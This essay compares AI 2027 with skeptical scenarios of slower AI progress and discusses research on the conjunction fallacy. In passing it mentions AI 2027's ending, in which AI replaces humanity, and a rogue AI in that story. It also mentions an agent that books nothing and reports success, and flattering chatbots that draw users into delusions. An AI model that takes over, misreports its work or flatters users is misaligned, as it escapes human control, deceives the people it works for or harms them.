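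In this scenario, AI capabilities plateau, but companies still adopt AI everywhere and investors keep funding it, which is nearly the opposite of what Zitron or Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The blogger supports parts of the scenario with real cases, such as reports that workers in India reviewed 70 percent of the purchases in Amazon's supposedly automated shops, and a translator whose employer sends her poor machine translations to correct at the lower proofreading rate, although correcting them takes nearly as long as translating.

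The blogger says that the story is not a forecast and probably won't happen, and warns against mixing fiction with forecasting. The story requires better AI than existed in 2025, a public that likes AI much more, and a few very rich people powerful enough to ignore voters. The blogger still considers it more likely than the usual AI catastrophe, because it doesn't require superintelligence, and AI with perfectly good intentions could still kill people through incompetence. It could also happen while AI is improving, as long as people's trust in AI grows faster than its abilities. These arguments are good support for the first half of the story but weaker support for the nuclear war, which also requires a government to connect an untrustworthy system to its missiles.

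Diehl's *AI Slopocalypse 2027* parodies *AI 2027* almost chapter by chapter, with OpenSlop in place of OpenBrain and an AI that specialises in worthless internet content, or slop. In the story, China steals the model in February 2027. A month later OpenSlop is running 200,000 copies of SlopAgent-3, equivalent to 50,000 copies of the most annoying cryptocurrency enthusiast on Twitter, sped up thirtyfold. By 2030 humans lie in pods with brain implants, contentedly watching slop forever.

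Diehl's parody is clearly not a forecast, although some of the jokes have a serious side, as when AI tools mark essays that other AI tools wrote. It covers most of 2027 month by month, in more detail than any of the serious disappointing futures, because Diehl could borrow the plot, dates and numbers from the people he was making fun of. The borrowing also makes it a limited example of disappointing progress, since OpenSlop's AI, though useless for anything worthwhile, is superhuman at holding people's attention.

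### Slower AI that still does the office work

Within days of *AI 2027*'s release, Yitzi, writing as Yitz, published the reply that pleased the AI Futures Project. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025) accepted most of the technical assumptions in *AI 2027* but changed the politics.

A trade war lowers OpenBrain's share price in mid-2025 and puts many smaller AI companies out of business. By the end of the year people are talking about a second Great Depression. In late 2026 China invades Taiwan, and engineers at TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, destroy their factory to keep China from capturing it. A replacement will take more than four years to build. With chips scarce and Americans increasingly hostile to AI, the president limits the share of chips that OpenBrain may use.

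Even so, AI in this scenario is slightly better than people at most computer tasks by early 2027. China's leading developer has a model, A1, that is somewhat better than its best human researcher, and officials hope that thousands of copies will amount to thousands of extra researchers. But the copies think so much alike that they are worth about ten extremely fast colleagues, and research goes only three times faster. By the end of 2027 the economy is recovering, partly thanks to AI, but computing power has stopped growing and a new AI winter is on the way.

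The problem with A1 is the most interesting part, because it is a technical disappointment in a story that is supposed to differ from *AI 2027* only in its politics. It doesn't depend on the war. If copies of one AI really were such a poor substitute for different researchers, an intelligence explosion would be slower even with unlimited chips.

The winter in *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* is also mild, because the cost of computing halves during 2027 despite the shortage. If it kept halving every year, it would fall to about a thirtieth over the five years the world waits for new factories. Yitz didn't think this future was the most likely one, and offered it as a "semi-plausible" demonstration that the events of *AI 2027* weren't inevitable. The "optimistic" in the title is partly a joke, given the depression and the war.

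Three other writers answered the invitation in June 2025 with a story that runs to 2035. They sorted AI futures into three kinds. In low futures, new AI has little effect. In medium futures, AI changes a great deal without becoming superintelligent. In high futures, superintelligence brings utopia, dystopia or extinction. They wrote a medium future and dismissed the low ones in a sentence, because they considered at least a medium future "nearly certain" within five to ten years.

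In their story, the easy gains from teaching models to reason step by step run out in 2025. Chips make up about 41 percent of the cost of a data centre, so tariffs of about 32 percent on them raise that cost by 13 percent. Over the next two years agents become reliable and learn to work for long periods, but they hardly get any cleverer. In spring 2027 about 4 percent of people are still smarter than the best models. These models can do most office jobs but are little help with AI research, so there is no intelligence explosion.

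Employers stop hiring. Unemployment rises from 6 percent in the winter of 2026 to 2027 to 25 percent by the end of 2029, while the economy grows by 20 percent a year. The government starts paying every adult $1,000 a month. Most people spend their days on OpenConnection, an app that makes endless videos and artificial friends to suit each user. By 2035 medicine is advancing three times as fast as it did a decade earlier, few people have children, and humanity never gets to the stars.

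Growth of 20 percent a year would hardly disappoint investors, so this future would mainly disappoint people who were hoping for superintelligence or for a better use of human life. The scenario's weak point is its ceiling on intelligence. The writers suggest that human geniuses may be close to the limit for a system the size of a brain, but this doesn't explain why much larger computers would get stuck just below them. In the story, they do because each further gain requires an enormous amount of computing power.

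They also argued from the apparent absence of aliens. If other civilisations usually built superintelligence, some would have spread across the galaxy and humans would have noticed, so perhaps civilisations usually end up amused and passive instead. The absence has simpler explanations, such as life being rare. The writers expected to be wrong about many details and very probably about some of the larger points. They wanted to show a plausible future clearly enough for people to prepare for its dangers.

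### Slow diffusion without dates

Narayanan and Kapoor have thought harder about slow diffusion than anyone else in this group, and they say they expect it. They describe *AI as Normal Technology* as their account of the median outcome, although they don't give probabilities.

They expect change to be slow because an improvement in AI has to pass through several stages before it affects society, and each has its own speed limit. In slides about the essay, Narayanan gives an example of each stage. Researchers invent large language models. A company turns them into a product, such as an AI code editor. Some individuals start using it to make simple apps. Finally, people and organisations adapt, and software may become personal to each user. A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. Institutions can hold up the last one for decades. Air traffic control, for example, still relies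 on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though everyone can see the drawbacks of not modernising it.

In the world they describe, people and organisations remain in charge of AI, and controlling it takes up a growing share of people's work. AI as Normal Technology repeats two of the essay's more specific predictions, that AI won't do much better than teams of trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Better AI could prove these predictions wrong, but the main argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. When some readers came to view the essay more favourably after the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that one product shouldn't have changed anyone's mind, and neither should a breakthrough the next day.

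They use an analogy to defend their refusal to look beyond this world. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, people could usefully have thought about what an industrial society would be like, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have wasted their time. That limit is reasonable, but a reader who learns from the essay why a hospital or a law firm will be slow to change still can't tell whether to expect the world of advanced AI in 2040 or 2070.

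They have been more specific about the next few years, working with the people they disagree with. In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop where they tried to find something about the near future on which the two sides strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they couldn't. Carlini then drafted a joint article, which Narayanan, Kokotajlo and Lifland helped revise.

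In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both sides agree that AI will probably match or beat human experts on most existing tests within a few years, possibly by 2027 or 2028. They also agree that at the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to reliably book a flight to Paris. An AI can do well on average and still occasionally fail absurdly, for example by getting lost on the website, booking nothing and reporting success. Both sides expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet.

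They also agree that "strong AGI", which would match the best people at virtually everything but work faster and more cheaply, will probably not arrive before 2029. They think the world in early 2029 will probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs. The *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely", since their median dates, including 2033 for Larsen, were not much later. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years, while the *AI 2027* authors think it more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated within ten.

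AI 2027 is the most famous fast scenario, but by late 2025 the team that wrote it thought a fairly ordinary 2029 was more likely than the future it describes. Neither they nor Narayanan and Kapoor have written a story set in that ordinary 2029. Their joint article describes roughly what the world will look like at the end of the decade, but not which companies will still be in business, what investors will do while they wait, or how governments will respond when the promised AGI is late.

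### The exceptions side by side

There are also shorter sketches. In 2023 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Scott Aaronson outlined five possible futures for AI, including one they called "AI-Fizzle". Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, published a set of "bear case" predictions in 2025. The longer works compare as follows.

| Work | Type of author | Kind of disappointment | Dates | Level of detail | Does the author expect it? |
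|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Plateau", Centre for Future Generations | Think tank | Plateau, bust and slow diffusion | Mid-2025 to 2029 | Story told in periods of months, with two endings | Gives no likelihood |
| The Vastum story | Skeptic | Plateau with fast adoption | From the late 2020s, few exact dates | Long story with notes on real cases | No |
| *AI Slopocalypse 2027*, Diehl | Satirist | AI that is good only at making slop | Mid-2025 to 2030 | Often month by month, with a borrowed plot | No, it is a parody |
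| *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, Yitz | Writer who accepts most of *AI 2027*'s technical assumptions | Outside shocks | Mid-2025 to end of 2027 | Story in half-years | Not as the likeliest future |
| The OpenConnection story | Three writers who expect large effects | Plateau just short of superintelligence | 2025 to 2035 | Story told mostly season by season | As plausible, but probably wrong in important ways |
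| *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt | Skeptic about dates | Plateau | End of 2027 | About twenty predictions | Yes |
| *AI Bubble 2027* and its successors, Zitron | Skeptic | Bust | 18 months from 2025, then no timetable | Triggers and consequences for real companies | Yes |
| *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor | Slow-diffusion scholars | Slow diffusion | "Decades" | Causes and a general picture | Yes, as the median outcome |
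| Joint article, Asterisk | Both sides | No strong AGI before 2029 | Up to 2029 | List of shared expectations | Yes, but the *AI 2027* authors only barely |

The authors who expect the disappointing futures they describe wrote lists, triggers or general accounts. Those who wrote stories either don't expect them to happen, won't say how likely they are, or offer them only as plausible. The division is surprisingly clear, though nine works is a small sample and there may be a little-read story whose author does expect it to happen. By contrast, *AI 2027* is a story that its authors thought was fairly close to what would happen, though somewhat fast.

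Some kinds of disappointing future have fewer detailed scenarios than others. Several people have written scenarios with dates for a plateau. The bust is one episode among many in "Plateau" and in Yitz's timeline, and Zitron, who knows the most about how it might happen, declined to give dates for it. No one covered here has written a dated scenario in which AI keeps improving quickly but the economy takes thirty years to make use of it, although Narayanan and Kapoor believe something close to that.

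## Do skeptics have good reasons to distrust scenarios?

Skeptics who expect a disappointing future may stop at a list of predictions because they distrust stories about the future in general. Extra detail makes a story more convincing but less likely, and a long chain of events rarely unfolds as written. People also read fiction less critically than they read forecasts, and stories about imminent superintelligence may help the companies trying to build it. Psychologists have been testing the effect of detail since the 1970s. Their results mostly support the skeptics, but they also suggest writing more scenarios as a remedy.

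### Linda and the invasion of Poland

*AI 2027* reminded Marcus a little of Linda, the subject of a famous puzzle in psychology. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85 percent chose the second option.

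That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The probability of A and B together can never exceed the probability of A alone. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction fallacy and attributed it to resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller, so adding feminism makes the option seem to fit her better. When they described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone answered correctly.

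Tversky and Kahneman checked whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. They gave another group the option that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57 percent still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they asked students which description they would bet on to win $10, 56 percent chose the feminist bank teller. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better, but 36 percent still got it wrong.

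Tversky and Kahneman obtained the result most directly relevant to AI scenarios at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. They questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average answers were 0.14 percent for the suspension and 0.47 percent for the invasion plus the suspension, so participants judged the longer story more than three times as likely. Each participant saw only one question, so, as the LessWrong post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension without an invasion.

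The invasion seems to help because it supplies a cause. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by asking students about a Mr F., whom a health survey had picked at random. Fifty-eight percent said he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G., the figure fell to 29 percent. People are more easily fooled when the added detail helps to explain the rest, and a good scenario consists almost entirely of such details. In *AI 2027*, better coding speeds up research, which produces better AI, which draws the government's attention.

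Newer studies have confirmed the Linda result but not all similar results. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, recruited 1,032 people online and asked how many of 100 people like Linda would fit a description. One group guessed that about 10 would be bank tellers, while another guessed that about 19 would be bank tellers and feminists, though the second number can't be larger than the first. The same test didn't show this error with James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. People guessed that 18 in 100 men like him would be Republicans and 15 would be Republicans and artists.

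The wording of the question also matters a great deal. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults’ and children’s decision-making*, cite earlier studies in which 70 percent of people made the mistake when they rated probabilities from 0 to 100, but only 22 percent did when they counted cases out of 100. In their own experiments, thinking aloud made adults less likely to make such mistakes about people. The threefold gap comes from a single question in 1982, and neither team repeated the experiment on forecasters. The direction of the effect is fairly well established, but no one knows how much it inflates belief in a story with hundreds of events.

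### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict a major bowl invitation, but their predictions of the team's record didn't show the effect. In both experiments, some students also had to explain how the event came about, which made no difference.

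In 1982 Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter tried the same thing with events in people's own lives. People who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, came to think it was more likely to happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments of this kind and proposed that when people imagine or explain something, they temporarily assume it's true and check how well it fits what they know, looking for evidence that supports it and neglecting the alternatives. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, cite a study in which people still had the extra confidence a week later.

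In most of these experiments, people made up the story themselves. Reading someone else's may have a weaker effect. If so, the people most at risk are those who spend months writing a scenario. Scott Alexander told Patel that he had been thinking about AI for ten or fifteen years when he first saw the plot of *AI 2027*, then a giant spreadsheet, and that it made everything much more concrete. He recalled thinking, "Obviously we would get an arms race with China in that situation." He may well have learned something, but participants in the experiments that Koehler reviewed also became surer after an experimenter simply told them what to imagine.

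To find a way to reduce the bias, Hirt and Markman asked some people to explain one hypothetical outcome and others to explain two, then asked everyone how likely various outcomes were. Explaining a second plausible outcome reduced the bias, even if it wasn't the opposite of the first. Once people found that they could explain a second outcome too, they considered further possibilities on their own.

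This is nearly an argument for rival scenarios. A skeptic who worries that *AI 2027* influences its readers too strongly should want them to read something like "Plateau" as well or, better still, write their own. The two endings of *AI 2027* are less useful here because both follow an intelligence explosion. Critiques can partly help, because listing the reasons against an answer also makes people less overconfident, but they don't give readers another future to imagine.

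Producing more stories can also cause problems. In *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, Litchfield and Fan (2007) told people about staff thefts at a burger chain and asked for either one explanation or several. Producing several made people more willing to delay acting while they looked for information, but it could also make them feel they needed no more data because they already had more than one good explanation. They add that there are few rigorous studies of scenario planning, in which managers prepare for several futures at once.

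Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but that using them as the main way to estimate probabilities could be highly misleading. *AI 2027* is fairly defensible as an account of how chatbots could lead to superintelligence, but much less so if readers take how smoothly the story unfolds as evidence that it will happen.

### Eight steps at 5 percent

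Marcus quantified this objection by assigning a 5 percent chance to each of the eight steps he thought the story needed. Multiplying them gave him about 4 in 100 billion, and he concluded that he was far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

Marcus could multiply the chances this way only because he assumed, "for simplicity", that the eight steps were independent, meaning that one happening would not change the chance of any other. Without that assumption, the number used for each step after the first must be its chance given that all the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the first step still has a 5 percent chance, but each of the other seven has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all eight is then 0.05 × 0.8⁷, or about 1 percent, roughly 270 million times Marcus's figure.

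| Assumption about the eight steps | Chance that all eight happen |
|---|---|
| Each has a 5 percent chance, and they are independent | About 4 in 100 billion |
| The first has a 5 percent chance, and each later one then has a 50 percent chance | About 1 in 2,600 |
| The first has a 5 percent chance, and each later one then has an 80 percent chance | About 1 in 95 |
| Each has a 5 percent chance, and they all happen or none does | 1 in 20 |

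If eight steps each have a 5 percent chance, the chance that all eight happen could therefore be anywhere from zero to 5 percent, depending on how closely the steps are linked. Most of the technical steps in *AI 2027* are linked because they depend on how fast AI is improving. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that AI is on a fast track. If it is, each step has a 90 percent chance, and if it isn't, each has a 0.5 percent chance. Each step then has an overall chance of about 5 percent, as Marcus supposed, but the chance that all eight happen is about 2 percent.

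Ryan Greenblatt used the same idea in the reply to Steve Newman that the AI Futures Project endorsed. He asked Newman to imagine a billion copies of each of the world's 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking at 1,000 times normal speed. Mathematics involves many kinds of task, but treating each one as a separate obstacle would be silly, because the original mathematicians can already do them or learn to, so one capability removes many obstacles at once. A shortage of computing power and some of the political choices that Marcus mentions might still be separate obstacles.

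The corrected objection still has some force. A believer who gives each of the eight steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole story only about a 17 percent chance. A reader who finds each step convincing can easily miss this.

Marcus at least stated that he was assuming independence. *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, a newsletter with more than 5,000 subscribers, repeats his result as 0.0000000039 percent and calls the 5 percent figures generous. It leaves out the assumption, so readers would have had no way of knowing that the result depended on it.

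It is also unclear exactly what has such a low probability. Marcus writes that a late step would delay the whole timeline, and also that a missing step would make the scenario fail, which is a very different problem. If reliable agents arrive three years late and everything else follows, *AI 2027* has the wrong dates but most of its warning still stands. The event that Marcus calls practically impossible is even more specific. He means that within a decade AI will have replaced humanity with tame, human-like creatures, which is a detail from the last page of the race ending and isn't necessary for an AI takeover.

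A critic who shows that one story is unlikely has not yet shown much about its outcome, because the chance of an outcome is the sum of the chances of all the different stories that lead to it. If 1,000 different stories lead to the same outcome and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the outcome has a 10 percent chance, although anyone who bet on a particular story would almost certainly lose. But a scenario writer can't just assume that the other 999 stories exist.

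### Fiction and forecasting

The blogger who wrote the Vastum story, in which a company replaces its architects with a bad chatbot, added a warning that science fiction readers suspend their disbelief, when they should read a forecast skeptically. Stories are also bad at expressing uncertainty, because the writer has to say that one particular thing happened. And it is hard to judge from a story how much the writer knows. The blogger had only read up a bit on architecture, but a reader could mistake the details about damp and pipework for expertise.

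Marcus thinks *AI 2027* benefits from all this. With help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, he identified literary techniques in it, such as describing the AIs in neutral language early on and in more human terms later. He also complains that it is a thriller made to look like science with interactive graphs and many citations. Tversky and Kahneman noticed the same temptation in political analysts, who can make a scenario more convincing by adding plausible causes, even though each addition can only make it less likely. They quoted Pooh-Bah from *The Mikado*, who adds details to lend "artistic verisimilitude to an otherwise bald and unconvincing narrative".

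The scenario writers' main reply is that concrete stories expose assumptions that vague claims hide. Someone who says only that AGI is coming soon, as a chief executive might in a speech, gives critics little to dispute. *AI 2027* predicts that 4 percent of Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought this underestimated public anger, and the team defended its figure by noting that climate change had just scored 1 percent in the same poll.

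The same host's more important objection concerned the gap between passing tests and doing real work. He argued that some of the data an AI would need belongs to specialist companies or is known only to a few top researchers, and that an AI that succeeds 80 percent of the time is shockingly unreliable for anything it has to do alone. Lifland answered that this was "exactly the sort of disagreement" the team had hoped to draw out, and pointed to their separate timelines forecast, an attempt to estimate the size of the gap. The host had read it, and thought the team had ignored two of his four main concerns and assumed away a third.

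Peter Johnson, a commenter on Reddit and LessWrong, found a hidden assumption in one version of that forecast. It relied on a trend that accelerated so strongly that the starting point barely mattered. Johnson said the model would predict AGI within a few years even if the world's best AI were a sloth with an abacus. The team admitted that it had built this part in a "quick-and-dirty way" and should make clearer how much its conclusions depended on the accelerating trend. But it defended the trend as a real possibility and said it had relied more on a second method, which the problem affected much less.

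This is a good argument for being specific, but a weaker one for writing fiction. Johnson found the problem in the calculations, not the story, and Newman's argument about bottlenecks also came from reading a technical supplement. The story probably helped by attracting people who would never otherwise have opened the supplements, but the team could have published its assumptions without characters or plot.

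The story did prompt Wei Dai to ask why the rogue AI doesn't fight to keep its shared memory. Kokotajlo replied that he had thought of this before publication but kept the scene because he could see several ways it might make sense. For example, the AI might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or the committee might decide somewhere the AI couldn't see. Having to write the scene had shown Kokotajlo the hole, which is the benefit claimed in the reply about concreteness. But each of his repairs is an extra assumption. Tversky and Kahneman warned that a lawyer who fills gaps in the evidence with guesses can make a case more coherent, and therefore more persuasive, while making it less likely to be true.

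A concrete story does expose its assumptions, but mainly to people who are prepared to look for them. Most of the almost one million people who visited the website in its first few weeks were presumably not prepared to do that.

### Who benefits from the story?

Marcus complains that such stories help AI companies raise money and encourage an arms race, an objection that would apply however well they were written. In his view, the companies' case that AGI is close has serious flaws, and people stop looking at those flaws when an independent group tells the same story with more literary skill. He also thinks frightening everyone with superintelligence makes it seem unstoppable and achievable only by today's companies. He says AI safety advocates too often end up working as a marketing department for OpenAI.

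The writers have a good answer to doubts about their motives. Alexander told Patel that people find it hard to trust anyone in AI, because so many of them own shares that rise with the hype. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him millions of dollars in equity. After a scandal, OpenAI agreed to stop imposing that condition on its staff. Kokotajlo's refusal is strong evidence that he believes what he says, but it doesn't really address the complaint from Marcus, who mostly praises the team's intentions and objects to the results.

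It's much harder to say what effect *AI 2027* had on investors. A story in which AI kills almost everyone is an unlikely way to attract investment, though an investor might remember only that the technology is powerful and nearly ready. Investors also seem to have been enthusiastic before it was published. Safe Superintelligence had reached a valuation of $30 billion without ever making a product, an example the AI Futures Project used in its replies to critics to argue that investors would keep investing during an intelligence explosion.

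Alexander's own reaction to the draft lends some support to the worry about an arms race. He came away thinking that a race with China was obvious in such a situation, and this worried him. A hawk could reach the same conclusion and see it as a reason to move faster.

Whether the story does more harm than good also depends on whether it's roughly right. Marcus complains that *AI 2027* encourages short-term measures, such as limits on chip exports to China, over long-term research into safer kinds of AI. He has a strong point if superintelligence is twenty years away, but if it's three years away, most of that research will arrive too late. Readers therefore have to judge the timelines before they can judge the harm, so the objection can't be a reason to disbelieve the timelines. Asking who profits doesn't help much either, because skeptics can also gain from their position. Marcus ends his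 essay by asking people to subscribe to his newsletter, on the grounds that those who say AGI is near don't want them to read it.

This objection can't explain why skeptics write so few scenarios of their own, because a vivid story in which AI stops improving in 2027 and investors lose their money wouldn't help a company raise funds.

### Does a doubter owe anyone an alternative?

A juror can acquit a defendant without knowing who committed the murder. Similarly, a reader can reject *AI 2027* because its evidence is too thin without saying what 2027 will be like instead, since the people who make a claim have to support it. An alternative can still help. Tversky and Kahneman mention that a plausible story about a different killer may convince a jury that its doubt is reasonable.

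Alexander's complaint that there is no neutral position is right in one sense. Probabilities have to add up to 100 percent, so anyone who gives fast progress a 5 percent chance has given 95 percent to other futures. Grouping those futures together as "something else" is fine if the only question is whether to believe *AI 2027*, but it is of little use to someone who has to make a decision.

Suppose a city is deciding whether to build a power station for data centres. It expects to gain $100 million if AI progresses very fast and $40 million if AI spreads slowly but steadily, and to lose $60 million if there is an investment bust. Two skeptics advise the city, and both give fast progress a 5 percent chance. The first gives slow diffusion 60 percent and a bust 35 percent, so the city should expect to gain $8 million on average. The second swaps those two numbers, so the city should expect to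 lose $17 million. The skeptics agree completely about *AI 2027* and could have written the same critique of it, but the first should advise the city to build and the second should advise against it.

A skeptic who gives advice is in the same position as the city. When Marcus says that governments should put long-term research ahead of export controls, he is relying on some view of how much time there is and what will happen in it, even if he never writes it down. He could reasonably say that he is too uncertain to choose between futures, but that would still imply that he should spread his probability over several of them and that his advice should work tolerably well in each.

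Planners can also avoid assigning exact probabilities by looking for policies that do reasonably well in every future on a list. The Centre for Future Generations wanted officials to use its scenarios this way. The choice of policy then depends on which futures are listed, much as it would have depended on the probabilities. The Centre left business as usual off its list, so an official who used only its five scenarios would treat that future as impossible.

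## Why is a disappointing future harder to write and less rewarded?

A future in which AI disappoints is awkward to write, even for people who fully expect one. Fast progress makes one connected story, in which better AI helps to build better AI. Disappointment could have many causes, each fairly unlikely on its own, and a writer has to pick one. Writers also need time, money and a reason to write a scenario. The *AI 2027* team had more of all three than most skeptics do, though the difference is smaller and less straightforward than it looks.

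### Three shocks that never get into the story

The AI Futures Project's reply to Yitzi shows the difficulty. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each have a 30 percent chance of happening and are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, so at least one is likely. But each shock is unlikely on its own, so an author who writes a most-likely-step path, a story built by choosing the most likely next event at each point, will leave out all three.

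Even so, the smooth story is the likeliest single story available.

| What happens | Chance |
|---|---|
| No shock | 34.3 percent |
| A crash only | 14.7 percent |
| A war only | 14.7 percent |
| Unrest only | 14.7 percent |
| Exactly two of the three | 18.9 percent |
| All three | 2.7 percent |

A skeptic who says only that something will go wrong has a 66 percent chance of being right. If the same skeptic writes a story about a crash, with no war and no unrest, the chance falls to about 15 percent, less than half that of the smooth story. Now suppose AI could disappoint in ten independent ways, each with a 10 percent chance. The chance of at least one is still about 65 percent, but a story in which only a particular one happens has about a 4 percent chance, and the smooth story is nine times as likely. So the more ways AI could disappoint, the less plausible any particular disappointment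 looks beside *AI 2027*. A critique avoids this problem because it can mention all ten.

These numbers slightly overstate the skeptic's case, because shocks aren't independent. A war over Taiwan would probably cause a crash. If each shock still has a 30 percent chance overall, but a war would make a crash 80 percent likely and unrest is independent of both, the chance of at least one shock falls from 66 to 55 percent. A shock also has to be big enough to matter, so the skeptic needs to show that some of them would be serious as well as count them. The team accepted that a full recession might matter more than tariffs, but thought it would probably set AI back by a constant percentage while progress continued to grow exponentially. If only half of such shocks would seriously delay AI, each has a 15 percent chance of happening and causing a serious delay. The chance of at least one serious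 delay is then about 39 percent, which makes the smooth story more likely.

Surprises can also speed up progress. The AI Futures Project thought AI might improve up to about five times faster or slower during 2027 than in the story. In its reply to Yitzi, the project discussed only shocks that cause delay, and gave them as part of the reason its median dates were later than its most likely date.

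The team's tabletop exercise, in which players act as presidents and chief executives, leaves out disappointing futures more thoroughly than the story does. The AI Futures Project says the exercise starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The team chose that point because it considers it the last one at which the story is anywhere close to a robust prediction. Starting there makes sense for studying how governments might react to powerful AI, but most disappointing futures would have branched off earlier, so players can't explore them, and most runs end in superintelligence.

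Fast progress is also easier to write about because an author can extend existing trends. For 2025 and 2026, the team relied heavily on extending straight lines for computing power, algorithms and test scores. This method can be wrong, but it gives an author a number for every chapter. An author writing about a plateau has to decide when progress will slow, because the trend doesn't show when that will happen. A bust is also hard to date. Zitron wrote in 2025 that people asked him several times a day when the AI bubble would burst, and that he was hesitant to give a direct timeline. He thought the bubble ran on "vibes not returns", so its end would be an emotional reaction, which can't be dated from a balance sheet.

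That is a good reason not to forecast a date but a weaker reason not to write a story, since Zitron could have invented some dates and said they were invented, much as the *AI 2027* team did with details it thought improbable.

### Slow diffusion has few big days

In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project says that most of its case for AI's importance revolves around the AI labs, the government and the military. *AI 2027* can therefore follow a handful of people in these places from month to month, and one committee's vote can decide the ending. Slow diffusion is harder to write as a story because it happens across hospitals, law firms and town halls, and no single committee controls it.

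Narayanan and Kapoor argue that research can't run ahead of adoption. Steve Newman, who also wrote about bottlenecks in *AI 2027*, explains their reasoning in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. Inventors need lessons that come only from real use, so each round of progress has to wait for the last one to spread. AlphaZero, a chess program, didn't have to wait because it could learn by playing against itself, and after three hours it was better than any human in history. Waymo's driverless cars have been in development for about twenty years because each version has to be tested in painstaking trials on real roads. Newman recalls that the cars once crowded into a parking lot and began honking at one another in the middle of the night.

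The engineers no doubt learned something from the honking, and a slow-diffusion scenario would consist of thousands of incidents like it. The writer would also have to make very small changes interesting. If a technology spread evenly through a profession over thirty years, about 3 percent of the profession would take it up each year, and a chapter covering one month would describe an increase of less than a third of a percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide on AI as Normal Technology cites a real example from an American Medical Association survey, in which the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. That could change medicine if it continued for decades, but one year of it would give a scenario writer little to dramatize.

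The two sides disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now, which is where a scenario would start. The *AI 2027* team says AI appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after ChatGPT got its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users were using them on any given day. They distinguish deployment, when people get access to something, from diffusion, when people change how they work because of it. Unlike a product release, diffusion mostly can't be tied to particular dates.

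A writer who gets round this by jumping ahead five or ten years between chapters has to know what hospitals and laws will look like in 2045, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can. They count cars and social media as normal technologies, though both had social effects that nobody could have worked out from the technology alone. Their September 2025 guide corrects the many readers who took "normal" to mean mundane or predictable. Most observers didn't expect AI companion chatbots to become so common, or flattering chatbots to draw some users into delusions. Many people did predict that AI was about to swing elections, which hadn't happened by the time the guide came out. Narayanan and Kapoor write that even if AI stopped improving, its social effects three to five years ahead would be "anyone's guess".

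They recommend resilience, meaning institutions that can respond quickly to effects nobody foresaw. They call their thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction". Since they hope to persuade people to choose a gradual future, a story in which it arrives without anyone choosing it would not help their case.

This is the fullest reason any skeptic has given for not writing scenarios, and it is coherent. But it works better against writing one scenario and believing it than against writing several. Planners use sets of scenarios because they can't predict which future will happen. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes five, chosen partly as "thought-provoking, diverse jumping-off points", and nobody had to think any of them likely. Narayanan and Kapoor could likewise describe a few ways hospitals or courts might adapt to AI, including some that people would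 want to avoid.

### Skeptics don't share a plot

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against the obvious shortcut of taking *AI 2027* and stretching the dates. They say that many people have looked for a middle ground between that scenario and their own account, but that each is a coherent worldview with its own understanding of how technology changes society, and that mixing them risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

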